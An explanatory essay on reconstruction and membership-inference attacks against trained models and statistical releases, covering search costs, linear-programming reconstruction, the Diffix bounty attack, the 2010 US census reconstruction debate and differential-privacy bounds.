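# Reconstructing training data from a trained model: the cost of search, the role of membership tests and time-bounded adversaries

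## What it means to reconstruct a training set, and what exhaustive search would cost

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model fits a collection of examples, called the training set. The examples may be photographs, hospital records or private messages. Organisations often keep the training set private but publish the trained model or let the public query it, assuming that the model does not reveal the examples. In a reconstruction attack, an attacker tries to recover training records, in whole or in part, from the model or from some other release computed from the data, such as a table of statistics.

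Membership inference is a narrower task, in which the attacker already holds a candidate record and wants to decide whether it was in the training set. The answer alone can do harm. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. Anyone who reconstructs a record correctly has also settled its membership, but being able to test membership does not in general allow an attacker to reconstruct records, as Levi and Dagan (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*. To reconstruct a record with a membership test, the attacker also needs a supply of candidates, and most of the work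 comes from the number of candidates.

It is hard to define a successful reconstruction, and Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, doubt that one definition can cover every case. In their example, if every large collection of images contains the Mona Lisa, an attacker can output that painting, a genuine training record, without looking at the model. Wen and colleagues require the reconstruction to have the same number of records as the original training set. This guards against a similar trick, a program that prints every possible image and so includes all the training images.

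The usual remedy is to compare the attacker's success rate with a baseline, the rate achievable without seeing the release. The baseline depends on the prior, a probability distribution that describes what the attacker already knows about the data. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) uses the simplest kind, in which every record in the support (the set of possible records) is equally likely, so a single guess succeeds with probability one divided by the size of the support. An attack that names the right record 12% of the time is little better than guessing if the attacker had already narrowed the field to ten candidates, but the same rate would be a serious privacy failure for a record of 20 unknown bits, where a blind guess succeeds about once in a million tries.

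Attackers also differ in what they can access. Some see only the model's outputs (black-box access), while others have the weights themselves (white-box access), because the owner published them or someone extracted them from a product. An attacker may also know the training algorithm and its settings. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) assume the attacker knows both in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, on the security principle that a secret method is a poor defence. The attacker may know nothing about the training data, may have samples from the same or a similar source, or may be what Balle and colleagues call an informed adversary, who knows every training record except one.

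### Listing every dataset

Give an attacker the weights, the training algorithm, the number n of training records and unlimited patience, and there is an attack that needs no ingenuity at all:

1. List every possible dataset of n records.
2. Train a model on each one, with the owner's algorithm and settings.
3. Compare each resulting model with the released one.
4. Keep the datasets that reproduce it exactly and discard the rest.

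We assume for now that training involves no randomness. The true dataset always survives the search, because training on it produced the released model. If no other candidate survives, the attacker has recovered the full training set. If others do, the attacker cannot tell from the model which one is the true dataset, and can only use the prior to choose among them.

Balle and colleagues describe the same attack for the informed adversary, who has only one record to find. The attacker tries a fine grid of possible values for the missing record, retrains on each value together with the n − 1 known records, and picks the value whose model is closest to the released one. This is trivial when there are only two candidates, but they call it infeasible for high-dimensional records, such as images, and turn to other methods.

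Suppose a training set holds 10 records of 20 bits each, such as ten people's answers to twenty yes-or-no questions. There are 2^200 possible datasets of this size, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A machine that trained a billion models every second would need about 5 × 10^43 years to try them all. Ignoring the order of the records divides the count by about 10!, or 3.6 million, which still leaves roughly 2^178. An informed adversary who already knows nine of the records has to search only the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible values of the tenth. At one training run per second, that would take about twelve days.

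An attacker who knows none of the records can also reach that smaller number with a good membership test. The attacker tests whether each of the million possible records was in the training set, rather than searching over whole datasets. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) describes this search for tables, where the number of tests is the product of the number of possible values in each column. A table with an age (say 100 values), a sex (2) and a five-digit postcode (100,000) needs 20 million tests. The search is only useful if the test rarely errs. In the 20-bit example, a test that wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand would flag about a thousand false records, against ten true ones. Domingo-Ferrer also notes that the best current tests require the attacker to train several extra models, some with the candidate record and some without,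 to learn what difference it makes.

If each record is a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels instead of twenty answers, it has 784 bits and therefore 2^784 possible values, or about 10^236. That is too many to search even for a single missing image, so going record by record no longer helps, and neither does knowing all the other records.

| What the attacker lists | Number of trials | Exponential in | 10 records of 20 bits | 10 images of 784 bits |
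|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets (ordered) | 2^(n × d) | n × d | 2^200 | 2^7840 |
| Single records | 2^d | d | 2^20 | 2^784 |
| A prepared list of N candidates | N | neither n nor d, if N stays small | N | N |

Here d is the number of bits in a record. Searching over datasets takes time exponential in the total size of the data, while searching over records takes time exponential in d, regardless of the size of the training set.

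Domingo-Ferrer likens the search for a record to guessing a cryptographic key whose length in bits equals the record's information content, and puts the limit of feasibility at about 64 bits, as a rule of thumb. Large computing installations can run 2^64 trials if each takes very little compute, but retraining a model takes much more. The comparison is more useful for measuring a record by its information, because this accounts for what the attacker already knows. Nearly all of the 2^784 black-and-white patterns look like static, and an attacker who knows that the picture shows a handwritten digit can skip them. A good prior shortens the search, sometimes enormously. However, an attacker who tries the likeliest records first will find ordinary people before unusual ones, who Domingo-Ferrer observes have more to lose.

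### When training is random

Real training is rarely deterministic. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the examples, random alterations to the examples, network components switched off at random during training, and low-level software that sacrifices repeatability for speed. They held all of these fixed and trained a 14-layer image classifier twice, with the two runs differing only in one starting weight, by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can express. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. Both ended near 90%, but with very different weights. An attacker who retrains on exactly the right dataset from slightly wrong starting weights will therefore get a model that does not match,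 and step 4 will reject the correct dataset.

An attacker can sometimes reproduce the random choices made in training. Balle and colleagues mention developers who leave a fixed random seed (the number from which a program generates all its "random" choices) in public code, and models whose starting weights are public because their owners began from a published model. If a 32-bit seed is unknown, the attacker can try every possible value, which multiplies the number of trials by 2^32. Differences in hardware can also change the result of training. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. *Verde* (2025) traces differences between graphics processors to this effect and offers a software library that fixes the order. Without such measures, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform,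 but generally not bit for bit across processor designs or software versions.

Where chance remains, the attacker has to compare likelihoods. Each candidate dataset now leads to a whole distribution of models, and the attacker asks how probable the released model is under each distribution, then weighs the answer by the prior. Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, work this out exactly for an informed adversary and an owner who trains deterministically and then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight before release. For each candidate i, with prior probability π_i, the attacker retrains, obtains a model θ_i and computes

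score(i) = log π_i − ‖θ − θ_i‖² / (2σ²),

where θ is the noisy release and ‖θ − θ_i‖ its distance from the retrained model. Choosing the highest score is the best possible attack on this release. Suppose σ is 1 and two candidates give models at distances 1 and 2. The nearer candidate makes the release about 4.5 times as likely. If the farther one was ten times as probable to begin with, though, the attacker should still choose the farther one. As σ shrinks to zero the distance swamps the prior, and the rule turns back into exact matching.

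No one has such a formula for a neural network with random starting weights. The attacker would have to retrain many times on each candidate to estimate the distribution, so each candidate would take more computation to check, and there would be just as many to check. Not knowing the starting weights also hinders attackers who don't use brute force. The attack Balle and colleagues built against image classifiers failed when they withheld the initial weights.

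### Limits on the attacker

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows at most as fast as a fixed power of the problem size d, such as d^3, and in exponential time if d is in the exponent, as in 2^d. Going from records of 20 bits to records of 40 multiplies d^3 by eight and 2^d by about a million. Levi and Dagan apply this distinction to the search over records. Testing every candidate takes time proportional to the number of candidates, so the search is polynomial only if that number is, whereas natural data usually have an exponentially large support. Both terms describe growth, so strictly speaking they don't apply to a single model of fixed size.

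An unbounded adversary has no limit on computing time and can always carry out the exhaustive search. To keep a secret from such an attacker, the owner must leave the information out of the release or obscure it. A time-bounded adversary can take at most t steps, and for a polynomial-time adversary that limit is a polynomial in the size of the problem. The data are safe from these adversaries if extracting them would take too much computation, which is also how everyday encryption protects data. There is a good case for requiring protection against unbounded adversaries, because computers get faster, people find better algorithms, and an owner cannot recall a model that thousands have downloaded. The opposing argument is that real attackers have limited computing resources, and that protecting against unbounded ones makes models less accurate. Domingo-Ferrer takes this view and argues that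 defences that severely reduce accuracy may often be unnecessary.

Differential privacy is the main guarantee of the stronger kind. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With small ε and δ, swapping one person's record for another barely changes the probability of any release. The inequality applies to the release itself, so no amount of later computation on it can undo the protection. Margaryan and Gupta restate a bound on reconstruction: if an informed adversary's baseline chance of reconstructing the missing record is κ, the chance with the release is at most e^ε × κ + δ. With ε = 1, negligible δ and ten equally likely candidates, the chance is at most 27%, up from 10%. NIST reports that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for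 its 2020 release. At that value, e^ε exceeds 300 million, so the bound alone is uninformative unless the baseline is smaller than one in 300 million.

### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to each of the cases that follow, from database queries to language models. Does the released information determine the data? Can an attacker find the data in feasible time? Does finding them involve a membership test?

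Whether the release determines the data does not depend on computing power. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, gives the example of a straight line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Fitting (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives the same line, so nobody can tell from the line which pair produced it. Sometimes counting is enough to show that the release does not determine the data. A release of 32 bits can take only 2^32 values, so if the data are ten records of 20 bits, an average of 2^168 datasets must share each value. Even a large release may not determine the data, since *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that under some conditions infinitely many training sets fit the same neural network.

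An attacker who works through a list of candidate records needs a membership test to recognise the training records, but one who can solve equations for a missing record may never test a candidate.

Even if a model fully determines its training data, finding them may take too long to be feasible. The product of two primes determines both primes, but if each has thousands of digits, no known method on an ordinary computer will find them in a feasible time. Similarly, a released model may be consistent with exactly one of the 2^200 datasets in the small example. The data are then fully determined, but an attacker without a shortcut still faces 5 × 10^43 years of retraining.

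## Noisy answers to database queries: an exponential attack and an efficient one

Researchers found such a shortcut for databases well before they looked for one in trained models. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database holding one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether a patient has a disease. Outsiders cannot read the bits, but they can ask how many people in a group have a 1, and the database adds noise to every count before returning it. Dinur and Nissim asked how much noise it takes to keep the bits secret.

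Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, describe an attacker who already knows everything about each person except one secret bit. Queries select groups by this known information, such as women over 60 in one postcode, and never by name. If no two people share the same details, the attacker can in principle write a query for any group. If answers were exact, the attacker could learn a person's bit from a query that fits only that person. Noise prevents this, so the attacker has to combine many answers.

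### Asking every possible question

Suppose every answer is within αn of the true count, where α is a fraction such as 0.05. The attacker can then proceed as follows:

1. Ask for the count over every possible group of people. There are 2^n groups.
2. List all 2^n strings of n bits, and work out the counts that each string would give.
3. Discard every string that misses any of the answers by more than αn.
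4. Output any string that is left.

The true string always survives. Other strings may survive too, but none of them can be wrong on more than 4αn bits. Suppose a string has more than 4αn mistakes. Each mistake is either a 0 that should be a 1 or a 1 that should be a 0, so more than 2αn of the mistakes must go in the same direction. Let S be the people whose bits the string gets wrong in that direction. They all have the same true bit, and the string gives them all the opposite one. Of the true count of 1s over S and the string's count, one is therefore zero and the other is the size of S, so the two differ by more than 2αn. The database's answer for S is within αn of the true count, so the string's count is more than αn from the answer, and the attacker discards the string at step 3. The attacker doesn't need to know S beforehand, because the queries cover every group.

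With 100 people and errors of up to 5, a string with 21 mistakes has at least 11 in one direction. Say these 11 people all have a 1 and the string gives them all a 0. The database must answer at least 6 for this group, but the string predicts 0. That gap is larger than the permitted 5, which rules the string out. Answers with 5% error therefore expose at least 80% of the bits, whereas blind guessing would get about half of random bits right.

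So the noisy answers largely determine the data, but finding the data this way is infeasible because even a database of 100 people requires about 10^30 queries.

### Linear programming in place of the search

Dinur and Nissim's second attack uses fewer queries and takes less time to search for a string that fits the answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives a version in which the number of queries is proportional to n and each query covers a random group.

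A rough argument shows why so few queries are enough. Suppose a string is wrong on m bits. A random group contains about half of them, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, but the string's count is still typically off by around √m/2. If each answer is off by at most E, a surviving string can differ from the true count by at most 2E on any query. A string for which √m is much larger than E therefore has a fair chance of failing each query, and its chance of passing all of them shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. There may be nearly 2^n bad strings, but a multiple of n queries will probably eliminate them all. The survivors are wrong on at most some constant times E² bits.

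The attacker still has to find a survivor without listing all the strings. Linear programming does this by letting each unknown bit take any value between 0 and 1. If the noisy count over persons 1, 4 and 7 is 2.3, with an error of at most 1, the attacker writes

1.3 ≤ b₁ + b₄ + b₇ ≤ 3.3,

and does the same for every other query. Standard algorithms find a set of fractions that satisfies all such inequalities in polynomial time. The attacker then rounds each fraction to the nearer of 0 and 1. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* states the result: if the answers have error αn, the rounded string is, with high probability, wrong on at most a constant times α²n² bits. The proof needs more than the rough argument above, because it must also rule out bad fractional solutions.

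The efficient attack needs more accurate answers than the exponential one. Its bound is informative only if α²n² is well below n, so the error αn must be well below √n. For large n, √n is a tiny fraction of the database.

| People (n) | Error at which the exponential attack still recovers 80% | Queries it needs | Level the error must stay well below for the efficient attack (√n) |
|---|---|---|---|
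| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 2^1,000 | about 32 (3%) |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 2^1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) |

An error of 0.1% matters in practice because a statistician who surveyed half of the million people would get errors of about that size from sampling alone. A database that tries to answer millions of different questions more accurately than a large survey is open to the efficient attack.

The attack can work even when some answers are inaccurate. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, efficient reconstruction is possible if at least 75% of the answers have small error, and an inefficient attack needs only 51%. The groups do not have to be random either, since the attack can also use counts of people who share a few attributes, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. Some families of queries are safer, including histograms, which count each person in only one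 category. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) calls the general method "linear reconstruction". The attacker turns the released information into a system of approximate linear equations and solves it for the secrets.

### Answering from a random half of the data

A better algorithm cannot close the gap between 5% and 0.1%. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* shows this with a database that secretly deletes a random half of its records and doubles every count. The deleted bits don't affect the answers, so if the bits are random, an attacker can only guess them. Even an attacker who learns the whole remaining half will get only about 75% of all the bits right.

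The answers are still quite accurate. For a million people, a standard bound on sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality) implies that this database could answer 10^500 different queries, chosen in advance, and almost certainly stay within 5% on all of them. An attack that could recover 80% of the bits from a feasible number of answers with 5% error would also work on this database, which is impossible. An attacker who faces 5% error must therefore ask an exponential number of queries, no matter how they process the answers.

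Filmus, Moran and Nesterova (2026), in *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries*, prove a similar result for a secret point in d-dimensional space. The attacker chooses directions and learns the point's position along each one, with an error of up to δ. With unlimited queries, the attacker can locate the point to within √(2d/(d+1)) × δ, or about 1.41δ when d is large, and no strategy can guarantee better. The attacker needs a number of queries exponential in d to come close to this limit in high dimensions.

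Answering queries from a random half of the database is also a poor defence. It prevents anyone from reconstructing 80% of the database, but people in the retained half have almost no protection, because a query that matches only one of them returns twice that person's bit. Preventing reconstruction of most of the data therefore does not ensure privacy for each person. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* adds that membership inference can succeed even when the noise is far above √n.

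### Noise against an attacker with limited time

Dinur and Nissim concluded that any database of this kind must add noise of order √n to withstand an attacker who can ask as many queries as the efficient attack requires. Their 2003 paper, *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, also shows that noise of about √T, times some logarithmic factors, is enough against a time-bounded adversary limited to T steps. When T is much smaller than n, this allows much more accurate answers than noise of order √n.

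The theorem assumes that the secret bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the attacker starts out knowing nothing about them. The attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, then names one person as the target. The attacker then receives everyone else's bits and guesses the target's. The database is private if the guess is right with probability at most slightly above one half. The attacker has T steps for querying and another T for guessing, and the database draws fresh noise for each answer.

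Every query takes at least one step, so an attacker with T steps can ask at most T queries. This limit protects the data. An attacker who knows all the other bits can subtract them from each answer, which leaves the target's bit plus noise. Averaging T such answers divides the standard deviation of the noise by √T. Suppose there are a million records, 10,000 queries that all include the target, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 400, which is four times √T but only 0.04% of the number of records. The average has a standard deviation of 4, while the two possible values of the bit differ by only 1. The best possible guess is right about 55% of the time, and more computing power would not improve it. With four million queries, the standard deviation of the average would fall to 0.2, and the guess would be right more than 99% of the time.

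Unlike encryption's guarantee, this one would also hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power who can ask only T queries. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim restate the 2003 result in terms of the number of queries: a database must add a great deal of noise unless the total number of queries is small compared with the number of records. They argue that such a limit becomes more realistic as databases grow.

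The database operator has to enforce the limit across all users combined, because a hundred attackers with 10,000 queries each can pool their answers. The operator can't enforce a limit on published tables, since everyone can read every answer, so the effective T is the number of published statistics.

### Diffix

Some companies promised that their systems would answer unlimited queries with little noise, a combination that Dinur and Nissim had ruled out. One of them, Aircloak, sold its system Diffix as an off-the-shelf way to comply with European privacy law. It ran a bounty programme from December 2017 to May 2018, with prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, describe how they took part with a linear-programming attack.

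Cohen and Nissim's main difficulty was asking about random groups of clients, because Diffix added more noise for each extra condition in a query, and a random group normally takes many conditions to describe. They got round this by doing arithmetic on the client numbers. A typical query multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and counted the clients for whom a certain digit of the outcome was even. The digits are not truly random, but they were irregular enough for the attack. Cohen and Nissim produced 3,500 queries, each with a short description, by varying the prime, the power, the digit's position and the test applied to it.

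The data were real records of 827 loans from a Czech bank, and the secret was whether a loan had a particular status. The attackers knew the client numbers. They picked a range that contained 73 clients and asked their 3,500 queries, which Diffix answered with noise of standard deviation 4. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the linear program minimised the sum of all the errors instead of limiting each one. It recovered all 73 bits correctly, and the attack also made no mistakes on ranges with 110, 130 and 142 clients. An exhaustive search over 142 bits would have to consider about 5 × 10^42 strings, whereas each linear program took under four seconds in simulations on a laptop.

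The simulations also measured how much noise the attack could tolerate. With 100 records and 2,550 queries, average accuracy fell below 99% when the standard deviation of the noise reached 5 and below 95% when it reached 7. With the standard deviation fixed at 4, the attack needed 1,150 queries to pass 95% accuracy and 2,050 to pass 99%. The size of the database made little difference. Independent noise averages out, so protection depends on the size of the noise relative to the square root of the number of queries, as in the time-T guarantee. For 3,500 queries, that guarantee would require a standard deviation of at least 59, on counts that could not exceed 73. Diffix could not have given useful answers to that many queries about so few people while also protecting them.

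An attacker who does not know the client numbers can try to recover them the same way, treating presence in the database as the secret bit. Cohen and Nissim simulated this for 100 possible numbers, of which 12 were in use. The attack found 11 of the 12, with no false positives. It classified all 100 candidates at once, without a separate membership test. Cohen and Nissim had used exact counts to choose this range, but they believed that queries to Diffix would also have worked.

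Aircloak confirmed the attack and changed the query language. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which documents a later version, still lists linear reconstruction as a possible attack. Users can no longer specify which people an answer covers, which blocks the arithmetic trick. The attack now requires a text column with largely random contents, such as long serial numbers, and an attacker who knows all of its values.

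### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau tested reconstruction on a far larger scale, using its own published data. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, of which 6.2 million were inhabited. The Bureau added no noise to the tables, but it had swapped some households between nearby areas before compiling them. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 sets of these tables to try to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

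Reconstructing the record of a block's only resident takes no mathematics. In one such block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows that the resident is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. For larger blocks, the team treated every published count as an equation whose unknowns were the numbers of people with each combination of characteristics. Because those numbers must be whole, the team used a commercial solver for integer programming, the whole-number version of linear programming.

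A set of records that fits the tables may still be the wrong one, so Abowd and colleagues also calculated, for each block, how much any two sets that fit could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set fits, so it must be the set from which the Bureau compiled the tables. An attacker can establish this from public data alone. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the Bureau's file.

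These figures use 38 age bands, with single years up to 21 and wider bands above, because the block tables are no more precise. They also compare the reconstructed records with the file after swapping. Measured against the unswapped responses, 91.9% of the reconstructed records were correct with banded ages, but only 46.6% with exact ages.

### Could chance explain the matches?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the Bureau had never compared its match rate for exact ages with guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, and found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an expected match rate of 40.9% by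 chance, compared with the 46.48% the Bureau reported at the time. They concluded that the reconstruction did little better than a random number generator combined with a simple rule about race.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau's claim to have reidentified 179 million people rested on one of these reconstructions. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, predicted each person's race and ethnicity from the majority on the block and argued that the Bureau intends its statistics to support such inferences.

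The calculation of how far solutions can differ answers Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people in fully determined blocks, as long as ages stay in bands. His objection has merit for exact ages, because the block tables usually leave several possibilities. The width of the age bands also weakens the chance argument, since the 46.48% figure mostly reflects exact ages, which the tables never gave. Ruggles and Van Riper themselves write that one key table converts into individual records "with near-perfect accuracy", apart from the exact ages.

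They also cited a test in which the Bureau swapped half of all households and the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%, and they took this as a sign that most matches were accidental. In the later tests by Abowd and colleagues, agreement with banded ages was 91.1% when the Bureau swapped 5% of households and 62.6% when it swapped half. If most of that agreement were due to chance, heavier swapping should have reduced it much less.

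Abowd and colleagues concede part of the objection about reidentification. They linked the reconstructed records to a file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and checked how often this gave the right race and ethnicity for a named person. Over the whole population, with commercial data from around 2010, the reconstruction was right for 41.2% of the people it matched, while guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 45.9%.

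Abowd and colleagues reply that the average is the wrong test. If nearly everyone on a block is White, an outsider can guess that a given resident is White, and would make the same guess if that resident had never filled in the form. A census can hardly prevent such guesses and still be informative. A breach occurs when the attacker learns something only because the person's own answers went into the tables. The researchers therefore looked at people in fully determined blocks who differed from the majority on their block and were each the only person there of their sex and age band. The table gives the share of correct inferences for an attacker with accurate names and birth dates.

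| Source of the inferred race and ethnicity | Everyone | Unique people who differ from their block's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common combination on the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |
| The Bureau's own confidential file, after swapping | 85.3% | 95.6% |

For this group, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the attack's accuracy. The guessing rules even have an advantage over a strict baseline, because they use the published race tables for each block and a strict baseline would not use the release. The attack proposed matches for 2.4 million of the group's roughly 3.4 million people, and 2.3 million of those matches were correct. With the less accurate commercial data, it made 560,000 correct matches, with almost the same precision.

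Ruggles later argued that an attacker would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. This assumes that the attacker can't locate the errors, but an attacker can work out which blocks have only one solution and ignore the others. Ruggles and Van Riper make a better argument about harm. They note that few attackers would bother, because the census asks about basic characteristics that are often available from voter registers or property records. Abowd and colleagues respond that other census tables would expose more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted or a couple is of the same sex, but their experiment did not reconstruct those tables.

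The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, partly because of this work. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the share of correct inferences for the vulnerable group fell from 95.2% to 21.8%, about the same as proportional random guessing. Swapping half of all households instead lowered the share only to 77.9%.

### Why hard problems were easy here

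Integer programming is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Cohen and Nissim avoided this difficulty by allowing fractions and rounding them at the end, which works when there are enough answers about irregular groups and they are accurate enough. The census team kept the whole-number requirement and could still solve the problem with a commercial solver.

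One reason is that the census problem splits into small pieces. Most tables describe a single block, and an inhabited block has about 50 residents on average. The other reason is that there are many constraints. The 34 sets of tables contain about 5 billion independent statistics for 309 million people, about 16 per person.

One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents. Each resident's record can have any of 9,576 combinations of sex, age band, race and ethnicity, so there are more than 10^50 possible sets of 16 records. Two tables give the exact number of males and females in every age band, which leaves only race and ethnicity to assign, in at most 4 × 10^33 ways. Other tables show that four residents are White, twelve are Black and none is Hispanic, which leaves at most 1,820 ways to choose the four White residents. A breakdown of the White residents by age and sex reduces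 these to one. A solver makes such eliminations automatically, and each one rules out a huge number of combinations without examining them.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It implies that some sets of tables would probably defeat any solver, but the tables an agency actually publishes may still be easy to solve. Extra tables can also help the attacker by ruling out more solutions. When Abowd and colleagues added two tables about race to the other 32, the number of people in fully determined blocks rose from 83 million to 97 million. An owner who wants to rely on the difficulty of the search would have to show that the particular release is hard to solve, which was not true of the census tables.

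## Whether reconstruction needs membership inference

The census team recovered millions of records by solving equations, without testing whether any given candidate was in the data. Reconstruction therefore does not require membership inference in general, although an attacker who works through a list of candidates does need a membership test. Researchers often link the two, and it is easy to confuse the claim that reconstruction requires a membership test with the claim that anyone who can reconstruct records can also test membership. The second claim is true for the records the attack recovers, provided that the attacker testing membership knows the same things as the one reconstructing.

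### Attacks as games

Cryptographers often define security through a game between an attacker and the owner of a secret. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, describe privacy attacks on trained models in the same way, so that they can prove how one attack relates to another. Their membership game comes from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*:

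1. The owner draws n records from a distribution and trains a model on them.
2. The owner flips a coin. On heads, the owner picks one of the n training records. On tails, the owner draws a fresh record from the same distribution.
3. The attacker sees this record, the model, n and the distribution, and guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. This equals the recall minus the false-positive rate. A test that flags 60% of training records and 10% of fresh ones has an advantage of 0.5, and its guesses are right 75% of the time.

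A fresh record may match a training record. Salem and colleagues show that excluding such matches would reward attackers who never look at the model. Suppose half of all draws produce the same common record, so it is in almost every training set. If matches are excluded, that record will almost never appear on tails. An attacker could then get an advantage of almost 0.5 without using the model, by guessing heads whenever the record appears.

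The attacker in the reconstruction game is the informed adversary of Balle and colleagues. It knows all but one of the n training records and tries to output the missing one. In strong membership inference, the attacker has the same knowledge but is also given two candidates for the missing record and must say which one the owner used.

Most of these games don't limit the attacker's computing time, so a winning attack may take too long for anyone to run.

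### From a reconstruction to a membership test

A reconstruction attack can be turned into a strong membership test. Given two candidate records, one of which was in the training data, Balle and colleagues run the reconstruction and choose the candidate closer to its output. If the reconstruction's error is less than half the distance between the candidates, the closer one must be the true record. Salem and colleagues prove that if the attack gets this close with probability γ, the test has an advantage of at least 2γ − 1, so an attack that succeeds 90% of the time gives an advantage of at least 0.8.

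The formula is uninformative when the attack succeeds less than half the time, but even a rarely successful attack can provide a useful test. Yeom and colleagues use a different rule for attacks that predict part of a record, counting the candidate as a member only if the prediction is correct. Suppose an attack exactly recovers a missing 784-bit image 1% of the time and outputs an unrelated pattern otherwise. Checking whether the output equals the candidate gives a recall of 1% and almost no false positives. The advantage is only 0.01, but a positive answer is nearly certain to be right.

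Levi and Dagan note that the test only covers records that the attack outputs. Someone who extracts 50 records out of a million learns that those 50 were in the training set, but learns nothing about whether the rest were.

It follows that a release which defeats every strong membership test also prevents accurate reconstruction. This is one of the main arguments for differential privacy, which limits the advantage in strong membership inference to

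(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

With ε = 1 and negligible δ, this is 0.46. But an owner may only need to prevent reconstruction, not membership inference. At ε = 8, the bound allows an attacker to choose correctly between two candidates up to 99.97% of the time. If the missing record instead consists of 20 random bits, the bound e^ε × κ + δ keeps the chance of reconstructing it below 0.3%. Balle and colleagues likewise found, in theory and in experiments, that values of ε too large to stop informed membership inference can still stop accurate reconstruction.

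### A release that resists membership inference but not reconstruction

Suppose 10,000 people each flip a fair coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0, and a data owner publishes the total. Salem and colleagues prove that an attacker's advantage in the ordinary membership game is at most 1/√n, where n is the number of people. Here the bound is 0.01, so the attacker is right at most 50.5% of the time. However, an informed adversary, who knows the other 9,999 flips, can subtract them from the total and recover the last one exactly. Resilience to membership inference therefore does not imply resilience to reconstruction.

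This does not contradict the earlier result, because only the reconstruction attacker knows the other flips. Their total typically varies by about 50, which hides the effect of a single bit from the membership attacker. If the membership attacker also knew the other flips, it could settle the question by subtraction whenever the two candidates differed.

A model's owner may report that membership attacks on it do little better than chance. This is evidence of protection against attackers with the same knowledge as those in the test, but weak evidence of protection against better-informed attackers. The ordinary membership game also averages over typical records. Salem and colleagues warn that an attack with about 50% accuracy overall may be much more accurate for particular people, especially outliers.

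### From a membership test to a reconstruction

In the other direction, Salem and colleagues prove that any membership attack can be turned into a reconstruction attack, but a much weaker one. The attacker picks a candidate at random from the support, outputs it if the membership test flags it, and otherwise outputs nothing. The reconstruction advantage equals the membership advantage divided by the size of the support. For 20-bit records, even a perfect test gives a reconstruction advantage of only about one in a million.

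The theorem is weaker than it may appear. This attacker picks a record at random, so it names the right one no more often than blind guessing would. The proof compares the attacker's success with its success on a model trained on a different record, so the advantage comes from its ability to stay silent after a wrong guess. Salem and colleagues caution that a reduction with a very small constant can be misleading.

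An attacker can improve the odds by spending more time. With a good membership test, testing half the support gives the attacker a roughly even chance of finding the missing record, and testing all of it makes success likely. The table shows how the chance of success grows with time for an attacker who knows none of the 10 training records, each 20 bits long, and whose test has perfect recall.

| Candidates tested | Expected training records found | Expected false alarms at a 1% false-positive rate |
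|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 (all) | 10 | about 10,500 |

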